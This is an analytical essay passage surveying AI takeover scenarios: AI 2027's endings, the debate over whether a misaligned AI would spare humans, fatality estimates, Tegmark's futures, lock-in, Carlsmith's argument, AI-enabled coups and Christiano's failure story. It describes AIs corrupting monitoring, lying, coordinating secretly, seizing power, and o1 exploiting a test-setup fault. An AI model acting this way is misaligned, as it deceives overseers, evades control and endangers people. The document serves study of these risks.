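By 2029 in the scenario, humans are subjugated, because the AIs have corrupted the monitoring and captured the political institutions so that humans cannot take power back. To the people living through it, this would look like marginalisation, since machines do the work and nobody seems to be coerced. Hardly anyone tries to resist, so nobody notices the difference. OpenBrain's staff in June 2027 are a better example of marginalisation. They have lost their influence simply because Agent-3 does the work better, not because it is plotting against them. Humans are therefore marginalised first, then subjugated, then extinct, all within about three years. The three outcomes can be phases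 of a single history, so predicting one does not rule out the others.

Prosperity in the middle phase is also poor evidence about which ending is coming. Suppose that someone in 2029 puts the chance that the AI is hostile at 50 per cent, and that a friendly AI would never do anything alarming. If a hostile AI had a 1 per cent chance of revealing its hostility each week, a hundred quiet weeks should lower that estimate to about 27 per cent. If it would never reveal its hostility before it was sure of winning, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent however long the prosperity lasts. Consensus-1 is close to the second case, because waiting improves its odds. To learn more, people would need evidence that the AI could not control, such as a reliable record of its reasoning.

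### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, then question the copies separately. Their contradictory lies provide enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain replaces it with Safer-1, which has to reason in English, and does not train that reasoning to look good. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but it cannot plot in secret because people can read its reasoning. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By experimenting on Safer-1, researchers find a training method that produces aligned AIs, each of which then helps to check a more capable successor.

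This is close to the stepwise approach that MacAskill hopes for, and Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that their version makes optimistic technical assumptions. OpenBrain can delay only because the President forces its American competitors to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 per cent.

Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and, unlike in the race ending, remains under human control. The Oversight Committee that controls it now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The boom that follows is almost the same in both endings. *AI 2027* even uses nearly the same words in each to describe people happily losing their jobs in 2028, apart from the name of the AI. Most people go on to live on a basic income under AI surveillance, with little more influence than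 they have in 2029 in the race ending.

The scenario leaves open whether the committee keeps its power. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could not hold such power indefinitely while leaving democracy alone. It might give way to Congress and eventually the public, especially if some members exposed a plot by others. Or it might use the AIs to subvert democracy, after which it could probably stay in power for as long as it liked. Rodriguez and Cox, writing on the EA Forum in 2026, summed up the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which is more definite than the scenario itself. Rule by a small group of humans would not be displacement by another intelligence, but the slowdown ending also includes some displacement by AI. DeepCent's misaligned AI secretly bargains with OpenBrain's, betraying the Chinese government in return for a share of the resources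 in space.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan for avoiding such outcomes. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, require more openness from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

### How events have compared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65 per cent figure is an average by category, which they preferred because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power. Averaging every prediction separately gives 75 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached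 about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85. They had also predicted that the leading American company would have a lead of three to nine months, but judged the actual lead to be two months at most.

In their latest and more favourable grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate that events are moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo used 75 per cent as his working figure. At that speed, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The section on China has held up less well. In the scenario, Beijing merges the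 country's AI projects in mid-2026, but they see no sign that this has happened.

Kokotajlo's other estimates give a somewhat later date. One method starts from *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding at the leading companies, and assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. His median guesses are that *u* is now 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to *u* = 20. An automated coder would then arrive in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21, months, in spring 2028. The starting value is uncertain. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at around 4, while METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and considered that too low.

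Lifland and Kokotajlo may have graded their own forecasts generously, though they did publish their misses. More importantly, the grades cover only the early part of the scenario, which mostly extends existing trends. Kokotajlo and colleagues regard everything after 2026 as much less certain. AI companies could match the scenario's timetable for capabilities exactly and still produce systems that never try to take over, because the race ending also depends on the AIs' goals.

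The takeover also requires many copies of an AI to act together without permission, and neither grading tests whether real systems could do that. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people disrupt the takeover because Agent-4's copies struggle to coordinate once they have to write to one another in English, which lets weaker AIs read every message.

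## Whether an AI that had taken over would leave people alive

Consensus-1 kills people to clear space, and Sable's industry makes the planet unlivable. In each story, the AI no longer needs humans and has no reason to keep them alive. If it had one, the same takeover would end in subjugation instead of extinction. Writers who agree that a misaligned AI could take over disagree sharply about whether it would then leave people alive.

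### What an AI would gain by killing people

Soares set out the case for extinction in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argues that although the Sun holds far more energy than the biosphere, an AI that did not care about humans at all would take both, as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than collecting it used. If the AI also surrounded the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze, and people would die even if the AI never attacked them. Soares adds Bensinger's point that the AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival, and thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all for ever.

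Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should have put numbers on this. He guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, mostly by saving time. The fastest possible industrial growth would make the Earth unlivable for humans, and he thinks keeping it livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He considers the energy in plants and animals negligible by comparison.

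A delay loses resources because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Suppose, as a round figure, that everything now reachable became unreachable at a steady rate over ten billion years. A year's delay would then lose one part in ten billion of the total, and a month's delay about one part in 120 billion. Both are within Christiano's range.

Leaving the Earth its sunlight would also be cheap. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at a distance *d* its light is spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². The share of sunlight it intercepts is

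π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R* ÷ 2*d*)².

With *R* = 6,370 km and *d* = 150 million km, this fraction is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would still collect more than 99.9999999 per cent of the Sun's output, and the lost sunlight would be a smaller share of its total energy supply with each further star it reached.

Christiano concludes that because sparing humans would take so few resources, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources saved. One trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment or avoiding harm to people they mostly don't care about. He is also not persuaded that a very powerful AI would kill people to protect itself, since it could guard against them with less than a trillionth of its resources.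 The researcher Carl Shulman agreed, pointing out that even several superintelligent guards for every human would use few resources compared with feeding the humans.

Soares replied that he had only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He accepted that this doesn't show that everyone will die, because you would also have to argue that the AI won't care about people at all. He added a line at the top of the post to clarify its scope. Christiano thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill billions of people.

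Shulman thought the difference mattered because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He said overstating the chance of death would be like climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone.

### Why a small cost might still go unpaid

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone, as people commonly suggest. He compares the AI to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is equivalent to about $77 of that fortune. Arnault will not send $77 to a stranger who asks for it, even though he can afford to, because he has no reason to. Similarly, an AI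 that wanted as much energy as possible would lose a little by letting sunlight reach the Earth, so it would do so only if it had some reason to want the Earth lit.

Arnault is an awkward example because, as commenters on the essay pointed out, he has given roughly $100 million to charity. That is more than a million times the sum in question, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Other commenters replied that he chose the causes, and that there is no particular reason to expect a superintelligence to choose humans. But humans would have created the AI, and they would be asking to keep something they already have. Those facts would help only if the AI gave them some weight, so the answer still depends on Christiano's question of whether it would care at all.

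Yudkowsky largely accepts this. He says that his example depends almost entirely on the words "if he wanted to", and that an AI that wanted people to live would hardly need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, not counting the energy lost in growing their food.

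He also assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He expects AI companies to regard an easily satisfied system as a failure and build a more ambitious one. As evidence that training already produces persistence, he describes a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 used another fault in the test setup to start a new copy of the program and make it output the answer. This shows that o1 was persistent at an assigned task, but an AI can be just as persistent in pursuing a goal that needs few resources. His point about companies is stronger, because a single insatiable AI could use up the sunlight unless other AIs stopped it.

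### Reasons to spare people

The simplest reason an AI might leave people alive is that it cares about them slightly. Christiano thinks that minds acquire their preferences in a messy way, and that an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He could imagine putting the chance of this as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

Soares finds it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation, which he counts as killing people. The approving creatures at the end of *AI 2027* are an example. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness depends on many details, and that a mind with very different details would probably end up with something humans would not recognise as kindness. His objection that the AI would prefer an imitation is persuasive if the AI enjoys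 some feature of humans, because it could manufacture that feature in a purer form. The objection is weaker if the AI is merely reluctant to kill beings that already exist, since making new ones would not satisfy that reluctance.

Some people also argue that a superintelligence would always find it worthwhile to trade with humans. They infer this from the economic law of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky replies that the law assumes that both parties exist, and does not show that the stronger party gains more by trading with its neighbour than by taking the neighbour's land. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed, and many were slaughtered. For trade to be the AI's better option, humans would have to produce more from the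 Earth's sunlight than the AI could, which seems very unlikely.

The AI might instead keep people, or scans of their brains, in case it later met aliens who would pay for them. Soares thinks the AI could plausibly sell scans, but most people would say that someone whose body the AI had destroyed was dead, whatever happened to the scan.

David Matolcsi argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) that an AI might spare people in case it is in a simulation whose creators would reward it for doing so. Suppose that a civilisation like ours aligns its AI and comes to control a large part of the universe. It could simulate many worlds that are about to build superintelligence, in enough detail that an AI taking over inside one could not tell that it was in a simulation. If that AI left its humans alone and altered its own code so that it would never harm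 them, the civilisation would give it ten planets in the real universe. If it did not, the most it could expect would be a server to run on. An AI that took over the real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations.

Let *p* be the probability that the AI's world is simulated. If the AI spares the Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare the Earth if 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

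Ten planets may be too small an offer. If keeping the Earth livable delayed the AI's expansion by a month, the AI would lose only a tiny share of the reachable universe, but that share would contain far more than ten planets. The successful civilisation could offer more, since it would have similarly vast resources.

Soares mainly doubts that there would be enough successful civilisations to pay. He reckons that if success were as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, the survivors could barely buy the losers a single star with everything they owned. He also expects them to find better uses for their resources. Matolcsi thinks the odds are far better than that, and says he would pay from his own share. The scheme also requires the AI to take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, and to commit to the deal before it is intelligent enough to find out. Nobody knows whether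 real AIs would reason like this. Matolcsi does not regard the scheme as a sure defence, partly because many people could die during the takeover.

### How people might die anyway

An AI with only a weak reason to spare people might still kill them. Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. A short delay to protect people would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals, but in a war it could put the AI far behind. If two AIs were each doubling their industry every month, one that paused for a month to protect people would face a rival twice its size.

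Soares doubts that there would be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs avoid war by striking a deal instead. AIs that could make binding agreements could also agree to spare humanity while giving up almost nothing, although they might leave humanity out of the agreement. Cooperation between AIs would make a takeover easier, but it would also prevent the fighting that Christiano considers the most likely reason for people to die afterwards.

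People could also die in the takeover itself. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, thinks the takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI would probably kill more, because it would have fewer other ways to make sure of winning. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could add to the deaths. But an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to limit the killing. Slight concern for people would not protect them much at this stage, because an AI that would spend only a billionth of its resources on keeping people alive would still kill everyone if that raised its chance of winning by one in a million.

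An AI that cared only slightly about people could still protect them from its industrial growth, because doing so would delay that growth only briefly. But it might not preserve the Earth. Greenblatt estimates that avoiding catastrophic damage to the planet would take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources, and that keeping people only as uploads (minds copied onto computers) might take about a trillionth. Keeping them physically alive in shelters would take an amount in between. The AI might therefore boil the oceans and still keep some people alive in shelters.

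He also gives reasons why an AI that cared slightly about people might not spare them even in this case. An impatient AI might see a month's delay as a large loss, and rival AIs might be unable to agree on a slower pace. An AI might also never get round to sparing people because it was such a small priority, as human organisations often neglect things that would take little effort but have nothing to do with their main work. This last possibility is easy to overlook if one imagines a superintelligence as a perfect maximiser.

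Finally, an AI might want to kill people, or to change them so much that the result is as bad as death. Humans feature heavily in its training, so it could pick up strong and unwelcome preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on ones less specific than the fate of the people now alive.

### Estimates

Greenblatt expects about half of all living people to die if a misaligned AI takes over, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive isn't enough. This gives a chance of about 68 per cent (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI has a motive sufficient to keep people alive. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that do not want rapid growth, he puts the chance that the AI's industrial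 growth kills everyone at 15 per cent. He adds about 4 percentage points for AIs that want to kill or alter people and about 5 for extinction during the takeover itself, for a total of roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects around 35 per cent of people to die, so the overall expected share of deaths is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about 51 per cent.

This result depends heavily on his first number. A commenter who found the reasoning sensible put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing 85 per cent with 12.5, the midpoint of that range, lowers the chance that such a motive exists and is enough from 68 per cent to 10.

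Greenblatt's definitions are unusual too. He counts people as alive if they consent to uploading, even if their bodies are gone, but as dead if the AI rewrites their minds so thoroughly that they become someone else. Under the biological definition of extinction, the uploaded people would count as dead and the rewritten people as alive. His 25 per cent could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the chance that no *Homo sapiens* survives.

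Levin, another commentator, thinks that Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which billions die and billions live. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Levin also argues that hospitals, power grids and armies hold a disaster back until they fail, and then deaths rise abruptly. Finally, Levin compares superintelligence to air crashes, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak because an aircraft's passengers are all in the same crash, whereas humanity is spread over a planet. Very large disasters can also stop partway, as the Black Death did after killing roughly a third to a half of Europe's population. The argument about resistance is better, but an AI strong enough to disarm people would not need to kill them to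 end the threat.

Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures cover futures both with and without a takeover. If AI does take over, Levin expects it to kill 89 per cent of people on average. The 63 per cent may therefore consist mainly of futures without a takeover. If all of it does, and the middle cases kill about half of people on average, the expected share killed in a takeover is (0.29 + 0.04) ÷ 0.37, or about 89 per cent.

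| Source | Chance of mass death, given takeover | Expected share of people killed, given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About 50% that billions die | Not given |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 50% that more than 99% die; about 33% that everyone dies | Not given |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | About 25% that everyone dies | About 50% |
| Levin | About 78% that all or nearly all die (calculated from the figures above) | About 89% |

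These estimates are judgements, since no data on AI takeovers exist. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, and his numbers have changed a good deal. In an undated edit to his 2023 comment, he lowered his estimate of the chance that more than 99 per cent of people would die, from 50 per cent to about 20 per cent. That is lower than the chance he gave in 2025 that *everyone* would die. He doesn't think the exact figure should change what people do, since survivors would lose control of the future in any case.

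### Reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried to get a starting estimate from history instead of from an AI's possible motives. He identifies groups of past events, called reference classes, that the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) might resemble, and looks at how often those events led to extinction or a transfer of resources. He gives the most weight to the appearance of newly intelligent species, followed by known threats of human extinction. The other classes include earlier inventions, governments and corporations, existing AI systems and product defects.

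Freitas-Groff's estimates based on species depend heavily on which species he counts as relevant examples. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived, which is a frightening precedent if humans are the only relevant example. But chimpanzees and gorillas are intelligent too, and he knows of no species that they wiped out. Dividing the human figure by the eight living species of great ape gives about 6 per cent, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives about 0.1 per cent. He includes all three figures in his average.

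Earlier inventions are hard to use as evidence for a different reason, which is that none has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule to estimate the chance that the next threatening invention will do so. After *n* such inventions that did not cause extinction, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1), so after seven it would be about 6 per cent. Much of that figure comes from the rule's starting assumption, and nobody could have survived to observe an invention that did cause extinction.

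His averages for the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 run from about 0.03 to 4 per cent. The range is wide mostly because he uses two kinds of average. An ordinary mean lets a few high estimates dominate, while a geometric mean, which he calculates from the odds, gives the low ones more weight. His averages for the chance that AGI takes control of resources humans now have are about 16 to 26 per cent. He concludes that AI control looks much more likely than extinction, and recommends the figures only as a starting point.

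The comparison is not direct, because most of the figures for control are shares of resources, not probabilities. An average share of 20 per cent could mean a certain loss of a fifth or a one in five chance of losing everything. Dividing the extinction figure by the control figure also does not give the chance of extinction given a takeover, which is what Greenblatt and Levin estimate. The exercise still gives some support for treating control and extinction separately. In one projection that Freitas-Groff uses, about 16 per cent of mammal species die out within a century, so most would survive on a planet that humans dominate.

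## Survival under AI rule: Tegmark's scenarios and permanent loss of power

Estimates like Freitas-Groff's don't describe what life under an AI's control would be like. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) made the best-known attempt to do so in *Life 3.0*, which sketches twelve futures that might follow the race to build human-level AI. He chose them to cover the full range of opinion he had met among AI researchers, and he admits that nobody knows which will happen.

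*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) lists all twelve scenarios with a one-line definition of each. In four of them (benevolent dictator, protector god, zookeeper and gatekeeper), people live under a superintelligence they cannot overrule. In a fifth, libertarian utopia, many superintelligent AIs hold most of the wealth and power but enforce only property rights. The other seven have no superintelligence, keep it under human control, or leave no humans alive.

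### The dictator, the protector and the zookeeper

In the benevolent dictator scenario, the AI's makers work out how to make it want human society to flourish, then hand over control. Nobody is poor or ill, and machines produce everything people need. The AI has divided the Earth into sectors, including ones for learning, art, parties, wildlife, traditional farming and various religions, and people can generally move between them whenever they like. In every sector it forbids them to harm one another, make weapons or try to build a rival superintelligence, and it limits how many children they have. Each person wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch, punish, sedate or execute them. Only the AI could change this arrangement. Most people approve of it, and those who would like humans to have more say keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal.

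The protector god has just as much power but hides it. It improves people's lives only in ways that leave them feeling in control, and many of them doubt that it exists. Tegmark suggests that such an AI might have given Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s, and that it could prevent an accidental nuclear war in ways people would put down to luck. People mostly make their own decisions, but the AI may hold back their technology to stay far enough ahead to escape detection. They also suffer more than they need to, because the AI lets some preventable harm happen to avoid giving itself away. Nobody could change this arrangement either, and few people would know about it.

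The zookeeper AI keeps some humans for the same reason that people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. It gives them food, safety and enough variety to make them interesting to watch. They cannot leave or vote it out, and they occasionally lament their fate. Tegmark points out that zoos today serve their visitors more than their pandas, so he expects these humans to live less fulfilling lives than they could. He describes a similar outcome from a friendly AI designed to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. It confines them to a happiness factory, with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and uses the rest of the Earth for something else.

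All three are subjugation, although the protector god's subjects would not know it.

People are far more comfortable under the dictator than in the zoo, but they have no more power. The gatekeeper leaves them a good deal of power but doesn't promise comfort. Its only goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. It would sabotage researchers who tried, perhaps by erasing their memories, but it would leave everything else to humans, even if they caused great suffering or died out. Living standards are therefore a poor guide to how much power people have. The feeling of being in charge is also a poor guide, since the protector god's subjects have that feeling but are mistaken.

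### Why forced labour would probably not last

None of these rulers makes people work. Most writers on the subject don't expect forced labour to last, because an AI able to rule the world could soon build machines that work more cheaply than people. Tegmark says superintelligent machines would not need humans for anything and could do all human work "better and cheaper themselves".

He uses figures for AI research to explain how the change would happen. If an hour of human-level work by an AI cost $1 million, its makers would keep using human programmers to improve it. As they cut the cost towards $1 an hour, they would lay the programmers off. The same comparison applies to captives, who draw no wages but still need food, housing and guards. If these cost $12 a day for each captive, and each worked twelve hours, captive labour would cost $1 an hour. The AI would have no use for it once a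 machine could do the same work for less. A machine also needs no sleep, and building one does not take the twenty years a person needs to grow up.

Human workers have an advantage in energy use. A brain runs on about 12 watts, and Tegmark expects the first machines of equal ability to need more. But he also expects engineers to use those machines to design more efficient ones.

Forced labour makes most sense after an AI has gained power but before it has enough robots. Sable and the AIs in *AI 2027* need human workers for a time, but they don't have to enslave anyone because people build the machines willingly. Being useless to the ruler would spare people from slavery but would also weaken their position. Workers can strike, and a ruler who depends on them has to keep them fit, but people in a zoo have no labour to withhold.

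### Why AI rule might be permanent

Human tyrannies have all been temporary, and the economist Bryan Caplan examined why in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet and Chinese regimes outlived Stalin and Mao, but less committed leaders took over and loosened control. Caplan argued that totalitarian rule could become stable if one government controlled the world, since it would have no foreign enemies and its people would have no freer country to envy or escape to. It would also have to solve the problem of succession, perhaps by greatly extending its leader's life. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

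Caplan was writing about human rulers, but an AI would avoid several of the weaknesses he identified. It does not age, so it would never have to hand power to a less committed heir. It also would not need human soldiers or officials, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, an attempted coup in Moscow collapsed after troops refused to storm the parliament building.

An AI could also watch everyone. Tegmark quotes Wolfgang Schmidt, a former lieutenant colonel in the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Schmidt could tap only forty phones at a time, so he had to drop one person to add another. A government could now record every call, email and card payment in the world, and AI far below human level could search the records for signs of dissent. In the scenario Tegmark calls "1984", a human-led state uses such surveillance to enforce a ban on superintelligence research, and it lasts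 for many millennia without any single powerful leader.

A regime could outlast earlier ones, though, without being permanent. One with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has a roughly even chance of lasting 69 years, but only about one chance in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of lasting a thousand. A regime would need an average yearly risk of no more than about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

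Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), argue that AGI would make this technically possible. They think that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Humans could have chosen those goals, so the argument applies to the benevolent dictator as well as to a hostile AI. Such an institution would have to preserve its goals, ensure that the systems carrying them out interpreted them correctly and stayed loyal, and withstand natural disasters and opponents.

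Preserving the goals is the easiest part, because computers can copy digital records and correct errors in them. Suppose an AI keeps seven copies of a billion-bit statement of its goals, compares them every day and restores any bit that differs from the majority. If each bit has a one in a million chance of changing in a day, an error becomes permanent only if at least four of the seven copies of a bit change on the same day. The daily chance of this is about 35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴, or 3.5 × 10⁻²³, for each bit. Over a million years, the chance of any lasting error in the statement is about one in 80,000.

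This assumes the errors are independent. A fault in the checking program, or an intruder with access to all seven copies, could defeat the whole system. Still, human institutions have nothing comparable. Tegmark calls the Catholic Church the only organisation to have survived for two millennia, and critics fault it both for changing too little and for straying from its purpose.

Keeping the systems loyal is harder. People's goals change over their lives, and each generation reinterprets what its founders wanted. Once the founders are dead, nobody can ask them about problems they never imagined. The goals of an AI that kept learning might drift too, but it could store an unaltered copy of itself from the start of its rule and run that copy whenever it was unsure what its original goals implied.

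A misaligned AI would also face an alignment problem. If it built a more capable successor, it would have to make that successor share its goals, which its own makers had failed to do with it. It could refuse to build one, but that would be safe only if no rival could overtake it. This resembles Caplan's succession problem, except that an AI, unlike a dying dictator, could wait until it had a solution.

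An AI might also struggle to control its own parts. A message takes about 0.1 seconds to cross the Earth and return. Tegmark calculates that this would feel like a four-month wait to a small AI that performs an operation every billionth of a second. A ruler spread over the planet could not approve every decision, so it would need subordinates, even if none were human. Before Tegmark's fictional AI, Prometheus, escapes, it takes great care to ensure that its many modules will not turn against one another. Identical copies with identical goals might have little reason to rebel, but they might not stay identical after years of different experiences.

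The rule would last only as long as the ruler wanted it to. In the scenario Tegmark calls reversion, Prometheus helps cut the world's population to about 100 million, removes all modern technology and then destroys itself in a nuclear explosion. A benevolent dictator might also step down if it decided that people would flourish more by governing themselves, but humans could not force it to.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a claim about what is feasible, not a forecast. The technology that could keep a dictator in power could also protect a constitution that guaranteed people the right to change their government. Still, they answer the objection that AI rule must eventually collapse because every empire has.

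### Whether losing power is a catastrophe if nobody dies

Joe Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that permanent loss of power would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe. He had first published the paper as a *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. It has six premises, all concerning the period before 2070:

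1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically at a high level.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that nobody intended, and do great damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

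Carlsmith originally put the chance that all six premises were true at about 5 per cent, with a range from 0.1 to 40, and later raised his estimate to more than 10. He gave the sixth premise 95 per cent, assuming the other five were true, so nearly all of his doubt was about whether people would lose power rather than whether losing it would matter.

Carlsmith, like Ord, is concerned with humanity's potential. If AIs with unintended goals permanently hold all the power, the future will serve those goals, however content the survivors are. In the zoo that grew out of a friendly AI, for example, a billion people are safe and entertained, but humanity has lost the rest of the Earth and everything it might have done in space.

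The benevolent dictator is a harder case because people have lost just as much power, but they gave it deliberately to an AI whose goals are close to their own. Carlsmith's premise covers only power that AIs acquire against their makers' intentions, and his main reason for calling the loss catastrophic does not apply here. Someone who cares only about how well people live could call the dictator humanity's greatest success. At worst it would be what Ord calls a desired dystopia, a bad world that most of its inhabitants want.

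Their approval is weak evidence, though, because the AI educates every child and dissenters are afraid to speak. Some people also find their lives pleasant but meaningless, since doing science is pointless when the AI has already made the discoveries.

The most serious objection is that nobody can correct the dictator. It maximises its own model of human happiness, and if that model is wrong, the error could last as long as the dictator does. In an example that Tegmark doesn't present as an error, two women fall in love in a sector where homosexuality is a crime, and the AI makes them choose between prison and leaving for ever. The AI allows such sectors partly because its makers designed it to value the human diversity that exists today. A dictator built in 1700 to value the diversity of that time might still be enforcing the customs of 1700.

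Carlsmith's 95 per cent therefore seems reasonable for a misaligned AI but too high for a benevolent one. If the dictator's model were perfect, people would have lost only self-government, a loss only some would accept. But they would have to judge the model before handing over power, because they could do nothing about it afterwards.

### Cruel rulers and human rulers

Some writers argue that survival could be worse than extinction. They use the term s-risk for the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything in Earth's history. Tegmark describes a small-scale version in his libertarian utopia, where a vindictive person could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy, causing more intense and longer-lasting pain than any biological body could experience. A ruler whose power was locked in could do the same to billions of minds, and nobody could stop it. It is hard to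 deny that some future of this kind would be worse than one with no people in it, but that doesn't make such a future likely. An AI that was indifferent to people would have no reason to torture them unless their suffering was useful to it, for example as a threat against a rival that cared about them. It could also cause suffering on this scale by creating vast numbers of conscious minds for its own purposes without regard to how they felt, though most of those minds would probably not be human.

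The ruler might also be a person. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a head of state or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize power with very few human supporters. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only him, or an insider could secretly train such loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AIs to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and ensuring that no small group has sole access to the most powerful systems. Humans would still rule, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but their victims might be no better off than people under an AI. Tegmark says that whoever controlled a superintelligence could create anything from a world without disease or poverty to one where they lived as gods and used other people for entertainment.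 A human ruler might care more about people than an AI would, but might also want servants and worshippers, which an AI probably would not. The ruler would eventually die, unless the AI found a way to prevent it, but loyal AIs could go on enforcing the ruler's wishes.

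## Loss of control through many systems: the stories of Christiano and Critch

In most of the futures described so far, one AI, a few AIs or a small group of people ends up in charge. Humanity could also lose control to many separate AI systems, none of which rules the others. Paul Christiano and the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote two of the best-known accounts of how this might happen.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) doubts the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. In his story, companies and governments are already using AI widely when things go wrong. The story has two parts, a slow decline that ends "with a whimper" and a breakdown that ends "with a bang". He adds that if AI progressed fast enough, much the same problems could arise inside a single laboratory.

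### The slow decline

Trial and error works well when someone can quickly measure success. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help was good. It is also easier to reduce reported crime than crime itself, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to make this worse, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

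People would steer these systems with proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they actually want. Profit is a reasonable proxy for serving customers until companies find that manipulating customers and capturing regulators pays better. A police force that aims to reduce complaints might suppress them. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking that their money was having an effect on the world.

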